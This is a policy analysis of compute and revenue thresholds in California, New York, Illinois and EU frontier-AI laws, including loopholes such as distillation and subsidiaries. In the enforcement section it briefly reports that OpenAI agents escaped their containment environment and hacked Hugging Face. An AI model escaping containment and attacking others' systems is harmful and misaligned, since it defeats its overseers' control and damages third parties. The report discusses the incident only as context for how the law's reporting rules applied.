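New York originally planned a much stricter law. The Legislature passed the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) in June 2025, when SB 53 was still a bill. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on December 19 after agreeing with lawmakers on a chapter amendment, a New York procedure in which the governor signs a bill on the understanding that the Legislature will soon change it. Lawmakers introduced the amendment on January 6, 2026, and Hochul signed it on March 27, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. The amendment, the New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026), repealed and replaced the entire original article.

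| | Bill passed in June 2025 | Amendment signed in March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier model | More than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million in compute | More than 10^26 operations |
| Distilled models | Counted if made from a frontier model with more than $5 million in compute | No separate test |
| Company threshold | More than $100 million spent on compute for frontier models | More than $500 million in revenue, for the heavier duties |
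| Release standard | No deployment that creates an "unreasonable risk of critical harm" | None |
| Safeguards | "Appropriate safeguards" against unreasonable risk | Those in the developer's own framework |
| Test records | Detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests | No such requirement |
| Court orders | Attorney general may seek an injunction | No injunction clause |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

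New York changed its law mainly to match California's. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026), from a firm that tracks state legislation, says negotiators replaced much of the text with California's but kept several of New York's own provisions, including the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. Matching laws are cheaper for companies to follow, and MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* reports that OpenAI has endorsed the states' common approach as the basis for a de facto national standard. But uniformity alone cannot explain why New York adopted California's weaker standard instead of asking California to adopt its own. The amendment's findings emphasize transparency and give no specific reason for removing the release standard or the distillation test. CSIS's *Toward a Federal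 Framework*, a think tank's comparison of state and foreign laws, finds that the strictest state bills have failed while modest ones that mirror industry practice have passed, a pattern that New York also fits.

The amendment's largest change was to remove the release standard, along with the court order that would have enforced it. The June bill would have banned developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Developers would have had to judge that risk, and the attorney general could have asked a court to overrule their judgment. The ban would also have covered most of a developer's own uses of the model, because the bill defined deployment to include them.

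Removing the distillation test probably mattered less than it seems to. Suppose a company spent $20 million on compute to distill a frontier model into a smaller one. The June bill would have counted the smaller model as a frontier model, but it would have imposed duties only on companies that had spent more than $100 million in total on frontier models. A small firm that distilled someone else's model would therefore have had no duties. The test mainly affected the smaller models of companies that the bill already covered. Those models now count as frontier models only if their own training exceeds 10^26 operations.

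The new thresholds also moved some companies in and others out. A startup that had spent $300 million on training but earned only $30 million a year would have had every duty in the June bill. Under the amendment, it is an ordinary frontier developer, so it does not have to write a framework and is not subject to the main penalties. A company with $10 billion in revenue that trained a model just above 10^26 operations for $60 million would not have been covered by the June bill but is now a large frontier developer. Because the amendment drops the cost test, falling compute prices will no longer take models out of the law, as they would have under SB 1047.

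The amendment broadened the law in other ways. The June bill defined critical harm as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, and the final law lowered the casualty figure to more than 50. The amendment also imposed basic duties on frontier developers below the revenue threshold and created an office in the Department of Financial Services to administer the law.

### Who may revise the numbers

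None of the three laws clearly allows an agency to change the thresholds of 10^26 operations and $500 million. In California this was deliberate. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, earlier drafts of the bill would have let the attorney general revise the definitions by regulation. In the final law, the Department of Technology only makes recommendations to the Legislature.

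The department must consider whether developers can tell in advance if the law applies to them, whether the test is simple and whether outsiders can verify it. It must also align its recommendations with any federal definition, as far as that is consistent with the purposes of SB 53. It may recommend a different measure, an option that SB 1047 did not give its agency. But the change would require a bill, and the Legislature could ignore the advice.

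New York's office comes closest to having the power to change the thresholds, because it may adopt rules to implement the law "as needed". The law gives new reporting and publication requirements as examples, such as rules on information after an incident, but does not mention the definitions. It also separately requires the office to recommend updates to the law in its annual report. This suggests that the Legislature meant to keep control of the thresholds. If the office tried to lower the compute threshold by rule, a developer would have a good argument against it in court.

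### Can an official stop a model?

None of the three texts gives an official the power to stop a model because it is dangerous. SB 53 mentions injunctions only in its whistleblower provisions, which let an employee ask a court for protection against retaliation. New York's amendment and the engrossed Illinois bill have no injunction clause for safety violations. An attorney general in any of the three states can sue a large frontier developer for a penalty, but the developer could pay it and keep the model running.

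One provision in the New York and Illinois laws resembles an intervention trigger. It bars large frontier developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in either state without a current disclosure statement and payment of their share of the state's costs. This trigger is fixed, but the statement mainly identifies the company, its owners and its contacts, and neither law lets the state reject it because a model is unsafe. The specified penalty for operating without a statement is $1,000 a day ($365,000 for a full year), in addition to any unpaid costs. The state must hold a hearing before imposing the penalty.

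A state could try to stop a model under some other law, because all three acts leave existing remedies in place. California's Unfair Competition Law allows the attorney general to seek an injunction against unlawful business practices, and New York's attorney general has a similar power over repeated illegal conduct. Such a case might succeed against a developer that had never published a framework. It would be much harder to win against one that had complied with every duty and released a dangerous model anyway, because the release would not violate any of the three acts. The state would have its best chance of winning against a developer that had promised in its framework not to release such a model, and the most cautious developers are the most likely to make that promise.

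### Enforcement so far

California does not appear to have sued or fined anyone under SB 53 in the law's first eleven months. The New York and Illinois laws do not take effect until January 1, 2027.

California's SB 53 went unused in an early test. In 2026, OpenAI agents escaped the environment meant to contain them and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The state said the event did not meet the law's reporting threshold, Pho (2026) reported in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, an article for the local news site Mission Local. Senator Wiener responded that Newsom should have signed the original bill. The event fell outside the law's definition of a reportable incident, so a lower compute or revenue threshold would not have made it reportable.

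Outsiders also cannot easily tell how much developers have reported, because incident reports are exempt from California's public records law. Beginning on January 1, 2027, the state's Office of Emergency Services must produce a yearly summary of the incidents it has reviewed, with the companies' identities removed.

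## Is training compute a sound trigger, and how fast does it go out of date?

California, New York and Illinois all set the threshold at 10^26 training operations, and only their legislatures can clearly change it. The European Union starts from 10^25 but lets officials correct the result. Both approaches use training compute as a clue to how dangerous a model might be. Compute is useful for finding models that deserve a closer look, but it is a poor way to tell which of them are dangerous. A fixed threshold also goes out of date quickly, because rising spending pushes more models over it and better training methods let developers reach the same ability without crossing it.

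### The case for compute

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024), a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, gives the fullest defense of compute as a trigger. Its argument rests on scaling laws, which describe how a model's errors fall as developers train it with more compute. But compute predicts risk only through three imperfect correlations, between compute and errors, errors and ability, and ability and harm. If each correlation were 0.8 and nothing else connected compute to risk, the correlation between compute and risk would be only about 0.5. The correlation between ability and harm is probably the weakest, because harm also depends on how many people want to misuse a model and how well society can defend itself.

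Heim and Koessler prefer compute anyway, mostly for practical reasons. Developers can estimate compute before training, and outsiders can check it afterward without seeing the model's design or data, since cloud companies already bill by the chip-hour. Cheating is also hard, because large runs need so many chips. An Nvidia A100, an older AI chip, performs at most about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week, so a run of 10^26 would occupy 40,000 of them for three months. A developer can stay below a threshold by training with less compute, but the same methods will then produce a weaker model. Test scores are easier to manipulate, because a developer can make a model do badly on a test without removing the underlying ability. Finally, compute tracks cost. Heim and Koessler put the price of 10^26 operations at about $70 million in 2024, which was too much for universities and most small companies.

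They conclude that compute should serve as a first filter and should generally not determine which safeguards a developer needs. A crude measure can justify duties that impose little burden and are easy to reverse, such as notifying the government or testing the model. Measures that are more burdensome or harder to reverse need better evidence about the particular model. Some precautions, such as protecting the model from theft, can begin at the threshold if the developer may drop them once tests show they are unnecessary. The EU already uses this kind of filter for online platforms, which must assess the risks they pose to society once they have 45 million monthly users in the EU.

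*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* lists nearly the same advantages, but Heim co-wrote it too, so the agreement adds little independent support. The article also describes how compute could serve as evidence under a discretionary standard, where no threshold exists. A court deciding whether a developer could have foreseen a harm might treat a very large training run as one sign that the harm was foreseeable.

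### Hooker's objections

Sara Hooker, who led the research lab of the AI company Cohere, called current compute thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk" in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She argues that the link between compute and performance is weakening. On one public leaderboard, the best score among models with at most 13 billion parameters rose from about 39 percent to 77 percent in two years, and many far larger models scored lower. Aya 23, a Cohere model with 8 billion parameters, easily beat BLOOM, which has 176 billion.

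These comparisons count parameters, however, while the laws count operations. By the rule of six operations per parameter and token, an 8-billion-parameter model trained on 15 trillion tokens takes 7.2 × 10^23 operations, twice as many as a 100-billion-parameter model trained on 600 billion tokens. The leaderboard shows that small models are improving fast, but not that a company can lead the field with little compute. By contrast, *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, an article in the AI news publication Transformer, observes that the leading language models have consistently been those with the most training compute. The article dates from the time of GPT-4, though, and developers have since found other ways to improve a model.

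Hooker has a stronger argument when she says that nobody can predict which abilities will appear at which amount of compute, and that no government has explained why it chose 10^25 or 10^26. Heim and Koessler accept that abilities can seem to jump, and they explain the two numbers by comparing them with the models of 2024. The EU's threshold covered models at the frontier of that time, while the American one was set above every known model so that it would apply only to the next generation, and neither marked the point where danger begins.

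Hooker also objects that a count of operations gives the same result for a model with thorough safety training and one with none, and that it works badly for specialized models. Executive Order 14110 set a separate threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences. A protein model called xTrimoPGLM used six times that amount, and Hooker saw no sign that such models were clearly riskier than their predecessors. Heim and Koessler are themselves unsure whether compute thresholds make sense in biology. Data quality matters more there, and specialized biological tools need about 100 times less compute than general models, so many laboratories could exceed any useful threshold. Lowering the compute threshold would therefore be a poor way to address Governor Newsom's complaint about small, specialized models.

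Another problem is how to measure training compute. Developers can average several separately trained models into one, and Hooker found no guidance on whether to add up the compute of all of them. Heim and Koessler agree that there is no standard method but think the details matter little when compute grows fourfold a year. At that rate, an error of 20 percent equals less than two months of growth. That is a fair answer for a regulator looking at the whole industry, but for a developer whose model is 4 percent below the threshold, an error of that size could decide whether the law applies.

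Their main reply is that Hooker criticizes compute for failing at something it should not be used for. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) defends compute and cost thresholds on similar grounds. It accepts them for duties such as registration, where a mistake results only in some paperwork, and adds that compute and cost may be the only workable measures until governments have agencies that can evaluate models well.

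This reply works for the state laws, which use compute only to determine coverage. But the paperwork argument applies only to models that a filter catches unnecessarily. The number of dangerous models the filter misses depends on how old the compute threshold is.

### More models cross the line

According to Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI development, the compute used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, leading models would go from using a tenth of the threshold to exceeding it in less than a year and a half.

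In mid-2025 Epoch AI counted 33 models trained with at least 10^25 operations and could not rule out 22 more. A dozen developers had made the 33, and OpenAI, Google and Anthropic accounted for 19 of them. Only xAI's Grok 3 and, more speculatively, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 had estimates above 10^26. Many of these figures are rough. Where a developer disclosed too little, Epoch inferred compute from test scores. When Epoch tried that method on models whose compute it knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average.

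Two forecasts from spring 2025 extend the count. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) projected the total compute available for AI, assigned 30 to 40 percent of it to training released models, and divided that share among large and small models in the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) based its forecast on investment, chip prices and the number of notable models released each year.

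| By the end of | Above 10^25, Kumar and Manning | Above 10^26, Kumar and Manning | Above 10^26, Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) | about 10 |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) | about 30 (10–80) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) | – |
| 2029 | – | – | 235 (61–528) |

The ranges in Kumar and Manning's columns are 90 percent intervals, while Epoch's come from a cautious and an aggressive scenario. The two forecasts roughly agree for the end of 2026, but both use the same database, so any errors in it could affect both. The database includes only notable models, so the medians are probably too low. Kumar and Manning checked their method against the counts for 2020 to 2023, and every count fell within their intervals. However, they had also used data from those years to build the method, which makes the check weaker evidence.

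The 10^26 threshold applied to no known model in 2023 and now probably applies to a few dozen. The burden on regulators grows more slowly than the number of models, because a few companies make most of them. In the three states, the revenue threshold also exempts smaller newcomers from the heavier duties. However, Epoch counts a model and its later variants as one if they come from the same training run, while a developer may owe a new transparency report for each substantially modified version, so there may be more reports than models in Epoch's count.

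### The same ability needs less compute

Better algorithms and data reduce the compute needed to reach a given level of ability. If the required compute halves every *h* months, then after *t* months an ability that once took 10^26 operations takes

10^26 × (1/2)^(*t*/*h*).

If the compute needed to match a given model halves every eight months, it halves three times in two years. A developer could then match a model trained with 10^26 operations using only 10^26 ÷ 8 = 1.25 × 10^25, an eighth of the compute that triggers the state laws.

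The eight-month figure is the central estimate from a 2024 study of language models by Anson Ho and colleagues, which Heim and Koessler cite. It is still the usual reference point, but its uncertainty range is wide, at about 5 to 14 months. The table's three-year column is close to the current age of the 10^26 threshold, which first appeared in Executive Order 14110 in October 2023.

| Halving time | Compute needed after two years | After three years |
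|---|---|---|
| 5 months | 3.6 × 10^24 | 6.8 × 10^23 |
| 8 months | 1.25 × 10^25 | 4.4 × 10^24 |
| 14 months | 3.0 × 10^25 | 1.7 × 10^25 |

Even at the slowest rate, developers can by now train a model as capable as a 2023-style 10^26 model with compute well below the threshold. The study covered models released up to 2023 and measured how well they predicted text, so its rates may not hold for progress since then or for a skill such as hacking. Heim and Koessler point out that researchers have not agreed on which kind of performance to hold constant, and different choices give different rates.

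Cheaper chips add to the effect. By Heim and Koessler's figures, the computation a dollar buys doubles about every 2.1 years. The run that cost $70 million in 2024 would cost about $36 million two years later. With the efficiency gains as well, training a model of the same ability would cost about $4.5 million, which many more organizations could afford.

Compute thresholds can still work as an early warning. The leading companies also benefit from better methods while spending more, so a new ability will probably appear first in a very large model. If the compute needed halves every eight months, an ability that first takes 5 × 10^26 operations can be reproduced with 10^26 about 19 months later, though distillation can shorten the delay considerably. In the meantime, the first developer has to assess its model for catastrophic risk and report incidents, and the government can learn what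 to expect. After the delay, the law may not cover the developers who follow, even one as prominent as DeepSeek.

A legislature should lower the compute threshold over time if it wants to keep covering the same level of ability, but raise it if it wants to keep the number of covered models steady. Heim and Koessler treat the rate at which training becomes more efficient as an upper limit on how fast to lower a threshold. If society gets better at defending itself, or tests show that models of a certain size are harmless, a legislature would have reason to lower it more slowly or even raise it.

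One proposed fix is to measure "effective compute", which adjusts for better methods much as economists adjust prices for inflation. A law might set its threshold at 10^26 operations with 2023 methods. At the eight-month rate, a run of 10^25 operations three years later would count as 2.3 × 10^26 and exceed the threshold. This would hold the threshold at a constant level of ability, but only if everyone agreed on the adjustment. Heim and Koessler advise regulators not to use effective compute yet, because they would need confidential information to check it and developers could manipulate the tests behind it.

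### Compute spent after the first training run

Most training compute used to go to pre-training, the long first run in which a model learns from a large body of text. Heim and Koessler recommended in 2024 that laws count only that run. Later training typically added about 1 percent more compute, and at most about 14 percent in the large models they knew of, and recounting after every adjustment would have been burdensome.

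That advice is now out of date. When xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025, it said it had used reinforcement learning on the scale of pre-training. A threshold that excluded reinforcement learning could leave out half of such a model's training compute. The three state laws and the EU's AI Act avoid this mistake by counting later training as well.

Reinforcement learning makes training compute harder to count, because the model produces many attempts at a problem and then learns from the good ones. Suppose a developer generates ten attempts of equal length and trains on the best. Generating text takes about two operations per parameter for each token, and training on it takes about six. Generating the ten attempts therefore takes about 20 operations per parameter for each token the model learns from, so a developer that counted only the six for training would leave out more than three quarters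 of the total. The AI Act's preamble includes the generation of synthetic data in the total, while the state laws don't specify a counting method.

None of these thresholds counts the compute a finished model uses to answer queries. A developer can let a model reason for longer, or have it write many answers and pick the best. Hooker cites estimates that these techniques can improve a model as much as 5 to 20 times more training compute would. At the top of that range, a model trained with 5 × 10^24 operations would perform like one trained with 10^26. Heim and Koessler reply that the same techniques also improve the largest models, sometimes by more, so the models' ranking changes less than their abilities do. They suggest that regulators could set the threshold about ten times lower as a safety margin. But by Kumar and Manning's medians, a threshold of 10^25 would cover about three times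 as many models at the end of 2026 as one of 10^26.

*Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) argues that inference compute threatens the whole approach, because using more of it might make a model below the threshold as powerful as those above it. The paper also notes that a model of GPT-4's level, given 100,000 times the usual inference compute, might not be able to use most of it well. If the law counted inference compute too, the total would depend on how people use the model. The same model could be below the threshold when a student asks it one question and above it when a company runs thousands of copies for a week. Its developer would then lose one of the main advantages of a compute threshold, which is knowing in advance whether the law applies.

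### How the EU corrects its number

The EU's AI Act makes the fullest attempt to combine a fixed number with ways of correcting it. In the version adopted in 2024, Article 51 reserves the category of "systemic risk" for models with "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models, and for models that the Commission considers equivalent in capability or impact. Training compute above 10^25 floating-point operations creates a presumption of high-impact capabilities, but the underlying test is a judgment about capability. *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute*, by the law firm Fenwick, points out that benchmarks and other indicators can also establish such capabilities, so a small model with outstanding abilities can still fall into the category.

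| Device | Who starts it | Error it corrects | Timing in the Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presumption above 10^25 | Developer, by notifying the Commission | None; it settles ordinary cases | Within two weeks |
| Rebuttal | Developer | Over-inclusion | With the notification; no deadline for the Commission's decision |
| Designation | Commission, alone or after an alert from its scientific panel | Under-inclusion | At any time; the developer may ask for a review after six months |
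| Delegated act | Commission | Both | Parliament and the Council have three months to object, and can extend this by three more |

A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that its model will reach it. It can argue in the same notice that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk. If the Commission rejects the argument, the developer must evaluate the model, assess and reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. Heim and Koessler think it is sensible to let developers make this argument, because compute is a crude measure of risk and a developer whose model proves harmless can then stop taking precautions.

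The Commission can designate models that fall below the compute threshold. Besides the criteria already mentioned, Annex XIII requires it to consider training compute, the kinds of input and output, and the model's reach in the EU market. The market criterion has its own fixed trigger: the Act presumes that a model has a high impact if at least 10,000 businesses in the EU have registered to use it. The number of users shows how many people a failure would affect, which training compute can't show, but it doesn't indicate whether the model can help make a weapon. The three state laws have no equivalent criterion.

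The Commission can change the compute threshold by delegated act, a form of secondary legislation that takes effect unless Parliament or the Council objects. This is faster than passing a new law, which the American states would have to do. US federal agencies could move at a similar speed if Congress allowed them to issue a rule first and take comments afterward, an option that *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* recommends considering.

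Article 51 gives the Commission conflicting guidance on whether to raise or lower the threshold. It requires the Commission to take account of "algorithmic improvements or increased hardware efficiency" so that the threshold reflects the state of the art. Algorithmic improvements are a reason to lower the threshold, but state-of-the-art models use more and more compute, which is a reason to raise it. When EU negotiators agreed on 10^25 in December 2023, the largest known model, Google's Gemini Ultra, had used about 5 × 10^25 operations, five times the threshold. Grok 4 used about 5 × 10^26, fifty times the threshold. The Commission would have to raise the threshold to 10^26 to restore the old ratio, but lower it to about 4.4 × 10^23 to offset three years of efficiency gains at the eight-month rate. Epoch AI already knew of at least 324 models above 10^23 in May 2025.

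Heim and Koessler favor raising the compute threshold as the frontier advances, because the Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models and doesn't set a date for that comparison. Their reading is persuasive, and it means that the longer the Commission leaves the threshold unchanged, the more models the presumption will catch that are no longer among the most advanced, and the more developers will have good grounds to rebut it.

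The presumption has applied since August 2025 and takes effect without an official's decision. The other mechanisms depend on the Commission, whose enforcement powers over these models began only on August 2, 2026. According to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026), the Commission can now evaluate models, restrict their market access and fine developers up to 3 percent of global turnover or €15 million. Four months is too short a time to show how readily it will accept rebuttals or how long a contested designation will take.

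Staffing may matter as much as the legal text, because how well officials can correct a compute threshold depends on their capacity to examine individual models. The Commission's evaluation unit had 36 people when enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). Kumar and Manning's median forecast is 77 models above 10^25 by the end of 2026, or about two per person. Some of those models will never reach the EU market, but the unit also has to watch for dangerous models below the threshold.

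### Thresholds that follow the leading models

A law could instead define its threshold relative to the largest models, so that it moves automatically. *The Limits of Thresholds*, a policy paper by Cohere, a company that such laws might cover, suggests thresholds that change over time as an option. Hooker would set the threshold at a percentile of the models released in a given year and would combine several measures of performance in a risk index. Epoch AI defines a frontier model in its database as one that ranked among the top five by training compute when it was released.

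Kumar and Manning tested a threshold that covers every model trained with at least a tenth of the compute of the largest model so far. Their median forecast is a steady 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028, although the intervals are wide, from about 6 to 35. A regulator could plan its staffing around such a number, which it cannot do with a fixed threshold.

However, a relative line achieves this stability by exempting models that it would once have covered. If the largest run uses 5 × 10^26 operations, the line is at 5 × 10^25, and a model trained with 10^26 operations is covered. If the largest run grows fivefold over the next year, the line moves to 2.5 × 10^26, and a new model trained with 10^26 operations is exempt. That model is no less dangerous than it would have been a year earlier, and more people can afford to make it. Kumar and Manning observe that the choice between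 an absolute and a relative line depends on whether risk comes from the absolute amount of compute or from being ahead of other models. A relative line suits the danger of surprise, since nobody has yet studied the newest models or prepared for what they can do. It suits biological weapons much less well, because the help that a malicious person needs does not increase when a company trains a larger model.

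Coverage also depends on whether a relative threshold is a percentile or a fraction of the largest training run. A percentile threshold covers more models when developers release more small ones. The top 5 percent of 200 models is 10, while the top 5 percent of 1,000 is 50. If the threshold is one-tenth of the largest run, a single company can move it for everyone. If one developer trained a model with 5 × 10^27 operations, later models below 5 × 10^26 would not be covered, including some from its closest rivals.

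A moving line also makes it harder for developers to know whether they are above it, because its position depends on what competitors do. Kumar and Manning's example reduces this problem by fixing the line for three months at a time, though a large training run can last longer than that. Setting the line also requires knowing how large the largest run is. In its 2026 summary, Epoch AI still listed Grok 4, by then more than a year old, as the largest known run, although a year of fivefold growth would have produced one of 2.5 × 10^27. Growth may have slowed, but leading developers have also become reluctant to disclose how much compute they use. A regulator that required confidential reports could publish only the line each quarter, without naming the model that set it, but so few companies can train at that scale that rivals could probably guess which model it was.

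## Can developers arrange their affairs to stay below the line?

A developer can stay below a threshold on purpose or end up there without trying. In September 2024, the month of the SB 1047 veto, OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model that beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, say the bill almost certainly would not have covered it. Small models cost less to run, so OpenAI had a good reason to build one whatever the law said, and the threshold fitted badly. By contrast, a company that evades a law shapes its training runs, products or corporate structure to escape it while keeping the abilities that worried lawmakers.

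A clause against sham arrangements can deal with evasion, although someone then has to prove the motive. Only a wider definition would cover o1-mini, however, and it would probably cover harmless models as well.

### Getting more ability from fewer counted operations

In *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) examine four techniques that could keep a capable model below a compute threshold. They wrote about Executive Order 14110, the EU's AI Act and SB 1047, but the same techniques matter for the state laws that followed. For most of the techniques, they propose estimating how much training compute the technique saves and adjusting the threshold to match.

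| Technique | Estimated saving in training compute | Proposed remedy for a threshold of 10^26 | Treatment in the state laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy fine-tuning | None assumed | Count it once it exceeds 15 percent of the original compute | They count all of it |
| Distillation and other reuse of a trained model | Up to about 10 times | Cover the new model if the old one is above the threshold, or use a threshold of 10^25 | No special rule |
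| Expanding a trained model | 20 to 76 percent | Use a threshold of 5 × 10^25, or 2 × 10^25 to be cautious | They count the added training but ignore the saving |
| More compute per answer | About 100 times, for 100 to 1,000 times more compute per answer | Convert the excess into training compute and add it | They ignore it |

The simplest trick is to train a model with 9 × 10^25 operations, stop, and call the next 3 × 10^25 "fine-tuning". Pistillo and Villalobos would count fine-tuning only when it is large enough to add general ability. They use a scaling law in which a model's error falls in proportion to compute raised to the power of −0.15. To reduce the error by 2 percent, a developer must multiply compute by

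0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144,

which is an increase of 14.4 percent. They chose 2 percent because errors vary by about 1 percent by chance, so a smaller improvement might not be real. Rounding up gives the 15 percent rule, which applies to the total so that nobody can escape it with a series of small steps. The rule spares ordinary users, since fine-tuning typically takes less than 1 percent of the original compute. But Pistillo and Villalobos acknowledge an exception, a method that greatly improved a model's performance with only 0.1 to 1 percent.

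The state laws have no 15 percent floor, so relabeling the last part of a training run doesn't help a developer stay below the line, but dividing the work between companies might. If one company trains a model with 8 × 10^25 operations and another adds 4 × 10^25, the result is a frontier model, at 1.2 × 10^26, but neither company has used enough compute to be a frontier developer. The amended text from the New York State Senate partly addresses this by defining a "person" to include a "group of persons acting in concert", so two companies that planned the split could count as one developer. If the second company had instead downloaded a model that the first had released for its own reasons, nobody would have to produce a transparency report.

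### Distillation and New York's missing clause

Distillation is probably the most important gap. Orca, a model that learned from the outputs of ChatGPT and GPT-4, took about a tenth of ChatGPT's training compute. Pistillo and Villalobos also describe two related methods from reinforcement learning. In kickstarting, a trained model guides a new one. In one experiment, the new model matched one trained from scratch in 9.58 times fewer steps. In reincarnation, a developer reuses earlier training to match the old model with 10 to 15 times less compute, or to surpass it with 2 to 5 times less. None of these experiments was designed to measure savings under a law. In another comparison, the best distilled models needed 60 percent less compute than ordinary models of equal performance, only a 2.5-fold saving. A tenfold saving is therefore closer to an upper limit than to a typical result.

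A developer could also distill from a model it never releases. Suppose a company trains a teacher model with 3 × 10^26 operations, keeps it in-house, and sells a student model trained with 3 × 10^25. Under the state laws, the company becomes a frontier developer when it starts training the teacher. If the company is large, its safety framework must cover the teacher, including the risks of internal use. But the student is not a frontier model, so the company can release it without a transparency report and has no duty to report incidents involving it. Fenwick describes a European version, in which a company keeps the teacher off the EU market and sells only the student there. The Commission could still classify the student as a systemic risk if benchmarks showed it was capable enough.

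The bill that New York passed in June 2025 would have counted a model distilled from a frontier model as a frontier model itself if its compute cost more than $5 million. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) confirms that the March amendment removed this clause. Removing it mainly reduces the law's coverage of distilled models that large developers sell.

Restoring the old wording would still leave gaps. The New York State Senate defined distillation as a "supervised learning technique" that trains a smaller model, which would probably have excluded kickstarting and reincarnation. The teacher model also had to exceed the compute threshold itself, so a model distilled from another distilled model would not have been covered. A developer could also have distilled a model for less than $5 million, which buys 5 × 10^24 operations at a rate of $100 million for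 10^26.

A broader clause covering any model trained on a frontier model's outputs would also catch developers that collect ordinary web pages, because those outputs are now all over the web. To exclude them, the clause would need a minimum quantity, which developers could stay below, or a word such as "substantially", which someone would have to interpret. A threshold ten times lower for reused models has a similar problem, because the regulator must first find out that a developer reused a model.

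### Combined models and longer reasoning

Combining models is harder to address. Fenwick describes a "mixture of agents", in which language models see one another's answers before producing their own. Researchers combined six openly available models this way and beat OpenAI's GPT-4o on a test of which answers people prefer, although every component was below 10^26 operations. That test doesn't measure dangerous abilities, but the method could apply to those too. A law could add up the components' compute, but six models of 1.5 × 10^25 operations would total 9 × 10^25, which is still below 10^26. An office tool that consulted several very large models, meanwhile, might count as a frontier model.

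Pistillo and Villalobos propose a conversion under which a model trained with 10^24 operations would count as a 10^26 model if its developer gave it about 1,000 times the usual compute per answer. They doubt that many developers would find the extra cost worthwhile. If an answer normally costs a tenth of a cent, the enhanced version costs a dollar. That is too expensive for a free chatbot, but someone with one dangerous question could easily pay it. *Beyond Training* (2026) concludes that training thresholds remain useful for screening models but cannot govern what happens after training.

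### Low revenue, foreign owners and subsidiaries

The revenue threshold misses well-funded laboratories that sell little. Suppose a laboratory spends $2 billion a year on research, has $50 million in annual revenue and trains a model with 3 × 10^26 operations. It would have only the basic duties and fall outside the main penalty clause. It would not need to evade the law to stay below the threshold, because investors fund its research. The threshold also lags because it uses the previous calendar year's revenue. If the laboratory's first product earned $2 billion in 2027, the laboratory would become a large developer only in January 2028.

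Revenue thresholds are common in other laws. Bommasani and colleagues cite the US Fair Labor Standards Act, whose record-keeping duties generally exempt businesses with annual revenue below $500,000. A small employer can underpay only a few people, so revenue is a reasonable guide to the harm it can do. Revenue is a much worse guide for an AI laboratory, because fifty people with enough computing power could build a dangerous model.

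Moving the laboratory into a subsidiary would not help a large company, because the state laws count affiliates' revenue together. Selling through a partner might help, as long as neither company controls the other. If a laboratory licenses its model to a cloud company for $200 million a year, the cloud company could earn $3 billion from customers while the laboratory stays below the revenue threshold. If a developer sells the model outright, its duties may not pass to the buyer. New York's June bill would have made the buyer responsible if the developer transferred all its rights, but under the final text, buying a model does not make a company a frontier developer.

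Foreign developers mainly pose an enforcement problem. In *New York's RAISE Act* (2026), a critique of the unamended law, the law firm Burgher Gray warns that the attorney general has no practical way to obtain records or penalties from a Chinese developer with no US presence. The amendment didn't change that, and a lower threshold wouldn't either. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that the duties also don't pass to an American company that only hosts the foreign model.

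### Regulating the company instead of the model

Ball and Ramakrishnan would avoid many of these problems by basing coverage on the company. Their sample clause covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one.

Their first argument is that training compute is becoming hard to define. If a run fails and the developer restarts it from an earlier point, should the repeated work count twice? If a covered model discovers a better design, is a new model that uses it also covered, even if trained with little compute? States could answer differently, and companies would have reason to prefer whichever answer kept them below the threshold. Regulators might then spend their time auditing training methods without making anyone safer.

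Ball and Ramakrishnan also argue that many dangers come from the company as a whole. A spy might steal a training method, or a badly vetted employee might sabotage a safety system. Two models might be dangerous only in combination. Rules for banks and insurers depend on the institution's size partly because financial products change quickly, whereas drug regulators can examine one product at a time. Ball and Ramakrishnan think AI is more like finance, and they expect the leading companies to change more slowly than their models.

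The table applies their sample clause to the difficult cases, assuming that each large company spends more than $1 billion unless it says otherwise.

| Case | State laws | $1 billion research trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory with $2 billion in research spending and $50 million in revenue, above 10^26 | Basic duties only | Covered |
| Large company that sells a student of its unreleased frontier model | Company covered, but the student is not a frontier model | Company covered, and duties could extend to the student |
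| Startup that distills another company's model for $20 million | Not covered | Not covered |
| Foreign developer with no US presence | Hard to enforce | Hard to enforce |
| Three subsidiaries, each spending $400 million, one of which trains above 10^26 | Revenue combined with that of affiliates | Not covered unless a court or a further clause combines them |

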